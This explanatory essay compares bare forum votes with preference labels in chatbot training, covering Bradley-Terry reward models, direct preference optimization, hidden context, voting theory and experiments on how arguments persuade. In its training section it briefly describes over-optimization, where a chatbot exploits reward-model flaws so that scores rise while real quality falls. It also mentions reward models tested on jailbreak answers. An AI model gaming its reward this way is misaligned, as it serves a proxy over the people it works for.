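# Feedback without reasons in online communities and in preference learning

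## How votes and written reasons are collected on forums and in model training

A bare vote is a judgement of a piece of work given without reasons, such as a downvote on a forum post, a star rating, or a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer. Online communities use bare votes to decide which posts readers see first, and AI companies use them to train the models behind chatbots. Both sometimes ask for reasons as well. However, giving a reason takes longer than clicking, and the stated reason may not be the real one, so it is not clear that forums or companies benefit from asking.

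An author whose forum post is downvoted without comment learns that some readers disliked it, but has to guess whether they found it false, dull, badly written or out of place. In *Sharing my experience on the EA Forum*, a contributor to the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, describes a post that fell from about 8 points after 8 votes to 4 points after 14. If every vote counted for one point, the last six were five downvotes and one upvote, though the forum also has strong votes, which count for more. One reader had explained an objection, but the contributor still could not tell with any confidence why the others had voted as they did.

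A user of Gemini, Google's chatbot, who dislikes an answer can click "Bad response". According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, the user can then select a reason and type a comment, but both steps are optional. A user who stops after the first click tells Google that the answer was bad, but not what was wrong with it. Google also receives the conversation, so a reviewer can read it and look for the fault, much as the forum author can reread the post.

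### From silence to a rewritten answer

People can respond to a piece of writing in many ways, from saying nothing to rewriting it entirely, and most of these ways exist both on forums and in model training. The forum examples come largely from LessWrong, a site for discussion of rationality and AI. In *Why am I getting downvoted on LessWrong*, a newcomer called Oxidize asked why a post had fallen to −13 points. *LessWrong reacts* lists the site's reacts, icons with fixed meanings that readers can attach to what others write. Most of the training examples come from two linked datasets by the chip company Nvidia. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), raters (people paid or asked to judge model answers) compared pairs of answers. In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), raters criticised answers and rewrote them.

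| Feedback | On a forum | In model training |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | A reader disagrees and closes the page | A user gets a poor answer and leaves |
| Vote | A downvote on a post | A thumbs-down on an answer |
| Rating | The react "~40% likely" on a claim | A helpfulness score from 1 to 5 |
| Choice between two | A reader upvotes one reply and passes over its rival | A rater marks answer 2 as "slightly better" than answer 1 |
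| Reason label | The react "Difficult to Parse" | A ticked box, "Key information is missing" |
| Rationale | A reader prefers Oxidize's linked document to the post itself, and says why | One or two sentences on why answer 1 beats answer 2 |
| Critique | A comment that calls the post's claims vague and advises concrete ones | Two to ten sentences on how helpful one answer is |
| Rewritten answer | A commenter writes out a clearer version of a paragraph | A second rater edits the answer to mend the faults that the first raters found |

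Silent disagreement is disagreement that leaves no readable trace. This includes the disagreement of people who vote without comment or whose judgement is lost in an average. Some silent behaviour still carries information. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a common distinction between explicit feedback, which a person gives on purpose, and implicit feedback, such as a facial expression, which somebody has to interpret. A chatbot user who rephrases a question is arguably giving implicit feedback.

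Ratings and comparisons are both recorded as numbers, but they measure different things. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a rating as a mapping from one item to a value, in this case a whole number from 1 to 10, and a comparison as a judgment that one item is better than, worse than or equal to another. Researchers mostly collect comparisons because they assume people find them easier than absolute scores. However, a comparison does not show how good either answer is on its own. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winning answer is often just the less bad of the two.

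An example from the guidelines for the Nvidia raters shows what a rationale, meaning a written statement of why one answer or post is better than another, adds to a label. The question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. Answer 1 correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while answer 2 names England and gets both details right. Raters should prefer answer 1 because the user mainly wanted to know the winner. A label records only that preference. A rationale would add that answer 1 was better because it named the right team, despite its other two errors. The forum case in the table is similar. The reader found Oxidize's post a string of platitudes, but thought the linked document had started well, with experiments the author had tried on himself, and wrote "I would upvote a post about that."

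A critique explains what is wrong or right with a single piece of work, and often how to improve it. Wang and colleagues wanted critiques for *HelpSteer3* because a low mark for factual correctness does not show where the mistake is, which matters when an answer runs to thousands of words. Three to five raters reviewed each answer in 50 to 250 words, and a separate group then edited answers using the reviews. In the early rounds, some editors ignored the reviews and changed what they thought needed changing. When the researchers inspected such disagreements, they found that the reviewers were right much more often than the editors, probably because an editor who admits to a serious fault has to fix it.

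### How human judgements train a model

A chatbot starts out as a language model that has learned to predict text, which alone does not make it helpful. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for adding human judgement in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the system to imitate, then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which consist of two answers to one prompt and a label for the one the rater preferred. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

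From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. No rater ever wrote such scores down. They have to come out of the choices, and the standard tool for that is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If answer A has the score *a* and answer B has the score *b*, the chance that a rater chooses A is the logistic function of the difference:

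P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the difference is 1 and the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

Training uses the formula to find scores that fit the raters' choices. The reward model scores both answers in a pair, and the formula turns the scores into a probability for the choice the rater made. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example, it is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty over all pairs, which raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones.

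In the next stage, the chatbot answers a prompt, the reward model returns a single number (a scalar reward), and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this stage and no human labels, because the reward model stood in for the raters. They also penalised the chatbot for drifting too far from where it started. Without some such restraint, the chatbot can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, so that its score rises while the real quality of its answers falls. This failure is called over-optimization.

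A shorter method, direct preference optimization, trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* by replacing each score in the Bradley-Terry formula with a measure of how much more likely the chatbot has become to give that answer since this training began.

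Training uses very little of what a rater knows. The InstructGPT contractors ranked answers, rated their overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer gave harmful advice, but the reward model's loss function uses only which answer ranked higher. Lambert reports that in early work at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, which the researchers reduced to a two-way label for training. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists what the single score has to represent, including honesty, tone, length, taste and the rater's own culture.

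The loss is partly a deliberate tradeoff. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) order training methods by how much they compress human language, from methods that keep whole critiques to preference training, which they call "the maximal compression of verbal feedback". They still think the tradeoff is increasingly justified because comparisons are easy to collect in bulk, now that AI models can supply many of them.

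### Where the two settings match and where they differ

Forums and model training both reduce many people's judgements to one number, which doesn't show how divided those people were. On a forum, the software adds up votes, so a post at 4 points may have four upvotes and no downvotes, or 50 upvotes and 46 downvotes. In training, researchers average the ratings and may also discard some. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per pair on a scale from −3 (answer 1 much better) to 3 (answer 2 much better), kept the three that agreed most, and took the rounded mean. If five raters give −3, −1, 1, 2 and 2, the last three are kept, their mean is 1.67, and the label becomes 2, "better". The label doesn't show that two of the five raters preferred answer 1. The practice is defensible because an outlying judgement is often a mistake and a clean label is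 easier to learn from. But even careful raters often disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

A forum author can ask readers to explain a puzzling score. Oxidize asked about a score of −13 and was told that the claims were too generic, the style resembled a politician's speech, the text had typos, and the real content was in an outside document that few people would open. This advice was far more useful than the score, but it did not fully explain it, because one of the people who answered had not downvoted the post, and those who had did not have to reply. When nobody explains, an author can still guess at the reasons, and knowing the community helps. A reader of the EA Forum post guessed that voters disliked the proposal, or disliked the author's readiness to start something "hard to abandon" without consulting others first. The same reader said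 that downvoting is an easy way to express such feelings, while explanations take more effort.

A training algorithm cannot ask or guess in this way. In the Euro 2024 pair, it receives an answer with the wrong date and city, marked as the winner. Thousands of other pairs can correct for this, because answers with correct dates should tend to beat answers with wrong ones. This is the main argument for training on votes without reasons, and it is a good one when the pairs are numerous and varied enough for accidental features to cancel out.

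The people who run the training are only slightly better placed than the algorithm to know why a user voted as they did. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may send the entire conversation into training, even if the user has opted out of training. OpenAI also used thumbs data as a reward signal in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it soon withdrew. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar arrangement for the company's commercial products, in which Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's identity before using it. This protects the user, but it also means that a researcher can't ask the user to explain a baffling thumbs-down.

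Forum votes also help other readers decide what to read, which raters' choices do not. One person who replied to Oxidize advised ignoring any post with less than 50 karma, the site's name for its points. Because everyone can see the total, some people take it into account when they vote. A commenter in *Can we have what I’d call ‘responsible downvoting’ on the forum* distinguishes EA Forum voters who judge a post independently from those who consider whether its current score is too high or too low. *Downvotes are evidence* describes people there and on Reddit upvoting posts with negative scores to bring them back towards neutral. A downvote may therefore mean that the post is bad, or only that 40 points is too many for it. This ambiguity does not arise when raters judge independently, as they did in the Nvidia projects.

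The two settings partly overlap, because researchers have also made training data from forums. Wang and colleagues list Stanford Human Preferences, for online forums, and Stack Exchange Preference, for software engineering, among the early preference datasets. In such data, an upvote cast to lift a post out of the negatives can count as a judgement of its quality.

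## What theory says a bare vote or comparison loses

### How much a judgement can carry

Information theory measures a message by how much uncertainty it removes. The unit is the bit, the amount of information needed to settle a question between two equally likely possibilities. A choice between two answers therefore carries at most 1 bit, and a choice from a six-option scale carries at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Reducing Anthropic's eight-point scale to a two-way label cut the maximum information per rating from 3 bits to 1.

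Real judgements usually carry less than one bit. If a researcher already knows that one model's answers win nine comparisons in ten, the next result provides only 0.47 bits of information on average. Mistakes also lower the figure. If one answer in each InstructGPT pair really was better and the contractors erred independently, their 73% agreement implies that each picked the better answer about 84% of the time. A single choice then carried about 0.36 bits of information about which answer was better.

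The information in a written critique depends on how many possibilities the reader can rule out. A 200-word critique takes up thousands of bits on a disk, far more than a vote, but most of those bits only fix the spelling and wording. If an answer could have any one of eight equally likely faults, a critique that names the right one supplies 3 bits, whatever its length, and a long critique that fits all eight equally well supplies none.

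*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of learning on this idea. Its learner starts with a set of hypotheses about its task and rules out those that a comment contradicts. In one example, the learner guesses how a coin will land, and its hypotheses are that the chance of heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If it guesses heads and the reply is only "miss", it can't rule out any of them. If the reply adds that the coin seems to favour tails, it can rule out 0.5.

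### One set of choices, several explanations

Preference datasets are large, and many comparisons together can make up for how little information each one carries. But adding more comparisons doesn't help resolve an ambiguity that all of them share.

Suppose that in 100 preference pairs, the chosen answer is always both more accurate and longer than the rejected one. An "accuracy" reward model gives 2 points to the more accurate answer and ignores length. A "length" model gives 2 points to the longer answer and ignores accuracy, and a "mixed" model gives 1 point for each. All three score the chosen answer 2 points higher in every pair, which under the Bradley-Terry formula gives it an 88% chance of being preferred. They therefore fit the labels equally well, and another 10,000 pairs of this kind would not help anyone choose between them. But their predictions differ for a new pair with a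 short, accurate answer and a long, inaccurate one. The accuracy model gives the accurate answer an 88% chance of being preferred, the length model 12% and the mixed model 50%.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in robotics. A person wants a robot arm to pick up a box big enough for toys, and always prefers the large red box to the small blue one. A reward model can fit these choices perfectly by relying on colour, and will then favour a small red box over a large blue one. If the person adds that they chose the box for its size, this identifies the feature the model should use.

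The same gap is well known in causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that nobody can separate the effects of two perfectly correlated features, and that separating the effects of strongly correlated ones takes much more data. If accuracy and length favor different answers in only 5 of the 100 pairs, those five provide nearly all the evidence for separating their effects, and a few careless labels among them could mislead the model. They also describe a confounder that comes from the users. Doctors ask a chatbot more technical questions than other people do, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. If users judge only the answers to their own prompts, the data do not show how a layperson would judge the same text.

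Asking raters for reasons is one way to reduce the ambiguity in the 100 pairs. A rater who writes "I chose it because the date is right" gives evidence against the length model, provided the reason is true. This is weaker evidence against the mixed model, because a rater who mentions accuracy may also have been swayed by length. Pairs of equal length would test this directly, without written reasons. If researchers already suspect that length matters, using such pairs is probably the better remedy. Written reasons are more useful for identifying features that nobody thought to control.

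### Raters with different stakes

Confounding can arise even if all raters want the same thing. When they want different things, their votes also don't show how much each of them cares.

Suppose 100 people choose between options A and B. Compared with B, A makes 60 people better off by 1 point and the other 40 worse off by 5. Everyone correctly picks the option that is better for them, and A wins by 60 to 40. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes puts A ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Yet the average effect of A is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4. If the 40 had lost only 0.1 each, the average would have been +0.56, but the votes would have been the same.

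In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the training data "hidden context". They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

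They proved that a Bradley-Terry model, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen options, ranks the options by Borda count. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others, so with two options it amounts to majority rule. This ranking matches the order of average benefit if people's valuations scatter around the average in the same way for every option. The scatter differs in the example above, where A's effects range from +1 to −5 and B's are always 0. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone.

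Random error can reveal a little about how strong preferences are, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the 100 people chose with Bradley-Terry noise, those who gain 1 would pick A about 73% of the time and those who lose 5 would pick it less than 1% of the time, so A would lose with 44% of the vote. But the error soon stops revealing much as the stakes grow. If the losers lost 50 instead of 5, A's share would hardly change. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that even with such noise, anonymous comparisons do not determine the average benefit.

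Their examples show two further oddities of Borda count. In one, three equally common types of user judge summaries. The first type values long summaries at 4 points, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second swaps the scores for long and short, and the third gives medium summaries 1 point and the rest 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 points and medium ones only 1, but two of the three types prefer medium to long, and two of the three prefer medium to short. Direct preference optimization therefore favours medium summaries, though no type values them at more than 1 point. In the other example, raising one answer's share of the sampled data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of two other answers, even with unlimited data.

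Ignoring the strength of preferences also has advantages. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that it could be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences. A forum that let readers state how much a post had harmed them would give them a reason to exaggerate. Under Borda count, voters can still sometimes gain by misreporting their order of preference, but one vote per person limits the damage they can do.

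Some hidden context can also be detected in the votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on the dataset and tested them on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, one trained on the harmlessness half 4%, and one trained on everything 25%. The researchers then trained models that estimate a spread of scores for each answer. When they compared answers by the low end of one such model's spread, the rate fell to 13%, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts. The model's training data did not include which criterion the raters had used, though one word per pair would have been enough to record it.

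### Extra clicks in place of reasons

More clicks could recover much of what these votes lose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a pair on which anonymous raters split 50–50. The raters may have no stable view, they may form two firm camps, or they may have no preference and click at random because the form requires an answer. The votes look the same in all three cases, but a developer might average out noise in the first, personalise answers in the second and ask a better question in the third.

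Asking some raters the same question twice helps show whether an even split comes from firm camps or from noise. With firm camps, two randomly chosen people disagree half the time, but one person asked twice always gives the same answer. With noise, two answers disagree half the time whether they come from different people or the same person. An "I can't choose" button identifies the people with no preference. Saravanan and colleagues proved that the two measures together are enough to separate the three explanations, and confirmed it on synthetic data. Their proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent once that person's type is fixed. Real raters may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make noise look like conviction. Shirali and colleagues found that a second label from the same user also allows an approximate correction to direct preference optimization.

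Strength of preference matters even if all raters agree. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm given only which answer won can always pick the best model. One model may be slightly better than another on most prompts and much worse on a few, and the wins do not show which is better overall. According to *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), a small number of ratings that express strength can supply the missing information, and flags on especially poor answers would be enough.

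However, a finer scale can make things worse. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, proved that counting wins can recover a ranking better than using graded preferences. Suppose the better item wins 60% of comparisons, a third of all raters say "strongly" whatever the true gap, and a strong preference counts double. Adding up the strengths then takes about 13% more comparisons than counting wins to reach the same precision. The result assumes that once the winner is known, the stated strength is unrelated to the real difference in quality. If raters say "much better" more often when the gap is larger, the scale does carry information about the gap. An application to film ratings supported the theory, so the assumption has some empirical basis, but it excludes the kind of strength that mattered in the 60–40 vote.

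### Majorities that contradict themselves

Asking for reasons also creates a difficulty when a group has to combine them. Suppose three moderators judge a post on a forum that removes posts only if they are both false and harmful.

| Moderator | False? | Harmful? | Remove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

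Most of the moderators think the post is false, most think it is harmful, and most vote to keep it, so the group's judgements are inconsistent even though each moderator's are consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that no procedure, majority voting included, can accept every consistent set of individual views, treat all voters alike, treat all questions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements.

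If the moderators vote only on removal, the author learns that the post survived but not that two of the three found it false. If they also vote on the grounds, the conflict becomes visible, but the forum has to decide which votes count. The same conflict can arise in a training dataset when researchers take the majority on each reason label and separately on the overall preference, because the majority reasons may contradict the majority preference.

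### When a rationale adds information

In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) try to measure what a rationale contributes. Let Z be the rater's choice, S the prompt with its two answers, and R the rationale. They study I(Z; R | S), the number of bits of information the rationale adds about the choice for someone who has already read the prompt and both answers.

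To calculate it, they reduce the rationale to a single fact, namely which answer it favours. Let β be the chance that it favours the answer the rater chose, and *q* the chance, judging from the answers alone, that the rater chooses answer 1. Their formula then simplifies to

I(Z; R | S) = H(*q*β + (1 − *q*)(1 − β)) − H(β)

where H(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability *x*. The table gives the result for a pair that looks like a toss-up (*q* = 50%) and for one where answer 1 is the clear favourite (*q* = 90%).

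| How often the rationale favours the chosen answer | Bits added, toss-up | Bits added, clear favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (uninformative) | 0 | 0 |
| 75% (moderately informative) | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 90% (moderately informative) | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 100% (maximally informative) | 1 | 0.47 |

The pattern is plausible, since an explanation should help most when the choice is hard to predict. But the simplification removes most of a rationale's value. Under it, a rationale is maximally informative if it always reveals the vote, which anyone training on preference pairs already has. In the 100 confounded pairs, "it is more accurate" and "it is longer" would both count as support for the chosen answer, and the analysis could not distinguish them.

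Just and colleagues also compare how well models should generalise, meaning how far their error on new data may exceed their error on the training data. With rationales, the gap is at most

√( (2σ²/*n*) × (I(θ; Z) + δ + η₁) )

*n* is the number of pairs, σ limits how much the loss varies, and I(θ; Z) is the information the trained model θ has about the labels. Without rationales, I(θ; S | Z) replaces δ + η₁. It is the information the model has about the prompts and answers beyond what the labels contain. If the total in the inner bracket fell from 8 to 2, the limit would halve, the same effect as using four times as much data.

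The advantage depends on δ and η₁ being small, and both conditions are hard to accept. A small η₁ means that the rationale contains little apart from the verdict, but a remark such as "it names the right team, despite the wrong date" is valuable because it contains more. A small δ means that the model learns little from the prompts and answers once it has the labels and rationales, although a reward model is meant to evaluate answers. Just and colleagues only partly justify this condition. Their model is also given a rationale whenever it predicts a choice, whereas a chatbot's new answers come without one. The theorem also compares upper limits on error, and a smaller upper limit does not guarantee a smaller error. The better training results that Just and colleagues report with rationales are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem.

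### Learning from what went wrong

Xu, Nie and colleagues include the content of comments in their theory, where words can have a very large advantage. In their main example, a learner must find a hidden solution of several steps, with a fixed number of options for each step. They measure difficulty by the "transfer eluder dimension", which is roughly the longest series of tries in which the learner can still learn something new about the reward from each try, given the feedback on earlier ones. The last column below gives the results of their formulas for five steps with ten options each, leaving out constant factors.

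| Feedback after each try | Difficulty grows with | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | options to the power of steps | 100,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | options × steps | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | steps | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

The gap comes mainly from how predictable the replies are, rather than how much information they can carry. "Right or wrong" can carry up to 1 bit, and the position of the first mistake, counting "no mistake" as a sixth possibility, up to about 2.6. But a first guess has a one in 100,000 chance of being right, so the reply is almost certain to be "wrong" and removes less than 0.0002 bits of uncertainty on average. The position of the first mistake removes about 0.5 bits.

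Bare votes on small parts can provide some of this gain without language. If a reader ticked or crossed each of the five steps, the learner could test one option in every position at once and would need at most ten tries.

Xu, Nie and colleagues prove that, by their measure, learning from comments is no harder than learning from scores if the comments distinguish between hypotheses at least as well as the scores would. The learner must also be able to interpret the comments, which must not be random or systematically favour a wrong hypothesis. Their experiments on the games Battleship and Minesweeper compare ways of using the same verbal feedback, so they do not test whether comments work better than votes.

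*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) studies feedback in which the reasons may be wrong. A user has K hidden requirements from a list of H possible ones. The learner proposes a requirement, generates several outputs that satisfy it, and adopts it only if the user's replies never contradict it. If the replies can only refute a proposal, the number of proposals to test grows with H, because the learner has to search the list without hints. If a reply such as "I wanted something from the 90s" names a missing requirement with probability *p*, the number grows with K/*p*.

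With 60 candidates, three real requirements and *p* = 0.5, that suggests about 6 proposals with named requirements against 60 for blind search. The proven limits include large constants. For a 90% guarantee in this case, they are 857 proposals with named requirements and 246 for blind search, so the theorem guarantees an advantage only for longer lists of candidates. Li and colleagues nevertheless found an advantage at 60 candidates when they ran both versions on Mastermind, a game about finding a hidden sequence of colours. Blind search tested 51 proposals on average and succeeded 74% of the time, while the version that used named requirements tested 18 and succeeded 99% of the time.

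They then corrupted the reasons in a film recommendation task. When half of the named requirements were false, the learner that tested each one before adopting it still succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 8% for the best method that adopted them immediately. The test relied on an accurate detector of contradictions, which real users may not provide. The theorem also assumes that every wrong candidate conflicts with the user's real requirements. But someone who wants a 1990s comedy may be equally happy with a short one, so they would never complain in a way that showed "short" was a false requirement.

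### Many cheap votes against a few reasoned opinions

These theories are mostly about what one judgement can teach. The case for bare votes depends on having many of them, and its classic statement is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of being right. Then the larger the group, the more likely its majority is to be right, with the probability approaching certainty.

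If voters are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three of them is right 65% of the time, and among 101 of them about 98%. Three experts who write careful opinions and are each right 80% of the time are right 90% of the time by majority vote. About 40 of the 60% voters would match them. If accuracy on this one question were all that mattered, the written opinions would be worth collecting only if each took less than about 13 times as long as a vote.

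The theorem assumes there is a correct answer, but in the vote between A and B no answer was correct for all 100 people. The 60 and the 40 were both right about what was good for them, so adding voters would only have measured the split more precisely.

Independence is hard to secure. Forum voters can see the current score, and people who discuss a question influence one another. Even raters who work alone can be misled by the same cue. Suppose a long, confident, wrong answer fools most raters in a fifth of pairs, so that each rater is right 20% of the time on those pairs and 70% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is still 60%, but the majority vote of a large group will now be right on only about 80% of pairs, however many raters join. On the remaining fifth, a written opinion that points out the error could help more than another thousand votes, if people read it.

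Voters must also be right more often than not about the question on the ballot, and this can fail even when they judge each part of it well. Suppose the moderators of the forum that removes posts only if they are both false and harmful judge each ground correctly 70% of the time, independently. If a post meets both grounds, each moderator has only a 49% chance of recognising both. A majority vote of 101 moderators on removal would then be right about 42% of the time, and a larger group would do worse. If the same 101 voted separately on whether the post was false and whether it was harmful, they would almost always get both right.

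## Experiments comparing shown answers with spoken arguments

Psychologists have tested whether arguments can correct a group that votes would mislead, using puzzles that most people get wrong. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) let some groups discuss their answers and let others only see each other's answers, which is close to a direct comparison of reasons with votes alone.

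In Lyon, 226 first-year psychology students were given two puzzles. In the first, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The right answer is 5 cents. Most people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. In the second, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The right answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at John, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people choose "cannot be determined" because they don't know whether Linda is married.

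The students sat in 12 groups of 11 to 25. Everyone first worked alone for a few minutes, writing down an answer after 20 seconds and then once a minute. In six groups, each student then discussed the puzzle with up to eight neighbours. In the other six, students could look at their neighbours' answers but could not talk, and could write only their own answer. The researchers asked all the groups to reach a consensus.

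The table gives the researchers' statistical estimates of how fast the right answer spread. Each figure is the factor by which the odds (the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones) changed each minute, so 2 means the odds doubled every minute and 1 means they stayed the same.

| Puzzle | Groups | Odds multiplied each minute, working alone | Odds multiplied each minute, social phase |
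|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | Saw answers | 1.40 | 1.16 |
| Bat and ball | Discussed | 1.49 | 2.46 |
| Paul and Linda | Saw answers | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| Paul and Linda | Discussed | 0.69 | 2.51 |

If the ratio of right to wrong answers multiplies by 2.5 each minute, a group that starts with 20% right answers reaches about 80% in three minutes. If it multiplies by 1.02, the group reaches 21%. Seeing other people's answers did not speed up learning on either puzzle, and the small gains in the silent groups were too uncertain to distinguish from no gain. In the discussion groups, the right answer spread even when few students held it at first (2 out of 14 in one case and 3 out of 24 in another). It spread even though the most common confidence rating among students with a wrong answer was 10 out of 10.

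One discussion group began the social phase with no right answers to a puzzle and ended with none. Mercier and Claidière (2021) reanalysed the data in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* and reported that 3 of 12 groups had a correct majority before discussion and all 12 had one afterwards. This conflicts with the original report, because a group with no right answers cannot have had a correct majority. Only six groups held discussions, so the 12 presumably count each group once for each puzzle, and the figure after discussion should be 11 of 12 at most. The correction hardly changes the average result, but it matters for explaining it, because the students in the group with no right answers had nobody to learn from.

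### What changes a reader's mind

Showing answers without discussion may have failed because most students began with the wrong answer and so mostly saw it repeated. In a follow-up, Claidière and colleagues removed this obstacle by telling people online how 50 earlier participants had answered the Paul and Linda puzzle. Some people learned that 45 had chosen "yes" and 5 "cannot be determined", and others saw the numbers reversed. Nobody who had started with the usual wrong answer switched to "yes" in either case. When the researchers added one argument for each answer, 62% switched if the majority was right and 47% if it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

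Two more experiments tested other ways of changing people's minds about the same puzzle. In one, participants read either a complete argument or an incomplete one, such as "Not matter Linda's marital status this would be true". In the other, the experimenters told participants the correct answer, with or without an argument.

| What people with the wrong answer saw | Share who switched to the right one |
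|---|---|
| 45 of 50 others gave the right answer | 0% |
| An incomplete argument for it | 22.2% |
| The experimenters' word that it was right | 39% |
| A complete argument for it | 49.6% |
| The experimenters' word and a complete argument | 78% |

The zero is uncertain because at most about 30 people with the wrong answer saw the correct majority, so the true rate could be as high as 10%. That would still be far below the rate for even a poor argument.

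A lack of information in the votes cannot explain it either. If each of the 50 votes had been independent and had a 60% chance of being right, a split of 45 to 5 would have made the majority answer about 11 million times as likely as the other. People disregarded a tally that was strong evidence under the assumptions of the jury theorem. A forum's software or a training algorithm would have counted the votes and picked "yes", but given the real participants' initial answers, it would have picked "cannot be determined", which 77% of them chose. These experiments are therefore most relevant to cases in which a person has to learn from feedback, such as an author reading the reactions to a post, and less relevant to cases in which a machine adds the feedback up.

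The incomplete arguments are the closest thing in these experiments to a hasty forum comment. They persuaded fewer than half as many people as the complete ones, but 18 of the 26 people they persuaded then wrote a complete argument of their own, so those 18 must have worked out the missing steps. People who accepted the answer on the experimenters' authority understood it less well. Only 7 of 22 could justify it fully, compared with 25 of 40 who had also read an argument.

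This affects whether an answer can spread further. Claidière and colleagues passed arguments along chains of eight generations, with each new reader seeing an argument written by someone whom an earlier argument had convinced. The later arguments were as convincing as the earlier ones. However, the researchers passed on only complete arguments, so the chains show that convinced people can argue as well as those who convinced them, but not that they always do. Appeals to authority spread less well. The researchers gave 28 people with the wrong answer a message, presented as another participant's, that said only that the experimenters had called "yes" correct. Four switched, and only one repeated the message.

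The number of explanations matters too. The researchers simulated a population in which a tenth of people solve a puzzle alone. If half of the others accept and repeat a correct argument when they hear one, and each person hears one argument from the previous generation, the share who can give the correct argument settles at about 18%. If each person hears three, it settles at about half. An author who gets one explained downvote among many silent ones is closer to the one-argument case.

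### Arguments against confidence

In a discussion, people who are right may also sound more confident, and others may be following that confidence rather than their arguments. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested this in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* by showing 42 students in Paris printed arguments by other students about the bat and ball problem and two similar problems. The arguments contained no phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess". Students switched in 18 of the 40 cases where they had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one, and in none of the 35 cases where they had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one.

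A larger online test with the Paul and Linda puzzle gave similar results. The people who were surest of their wrong answer were no harder to persuade than the rest, and those who thought most highly of their own reasons were easier to persuade. To check that the argument's wording was not what was persuading people, the researchers changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which makes "cannot be determined" the right answer, and showed people the old argument for "yes". Only 1 of 26 accepted it.

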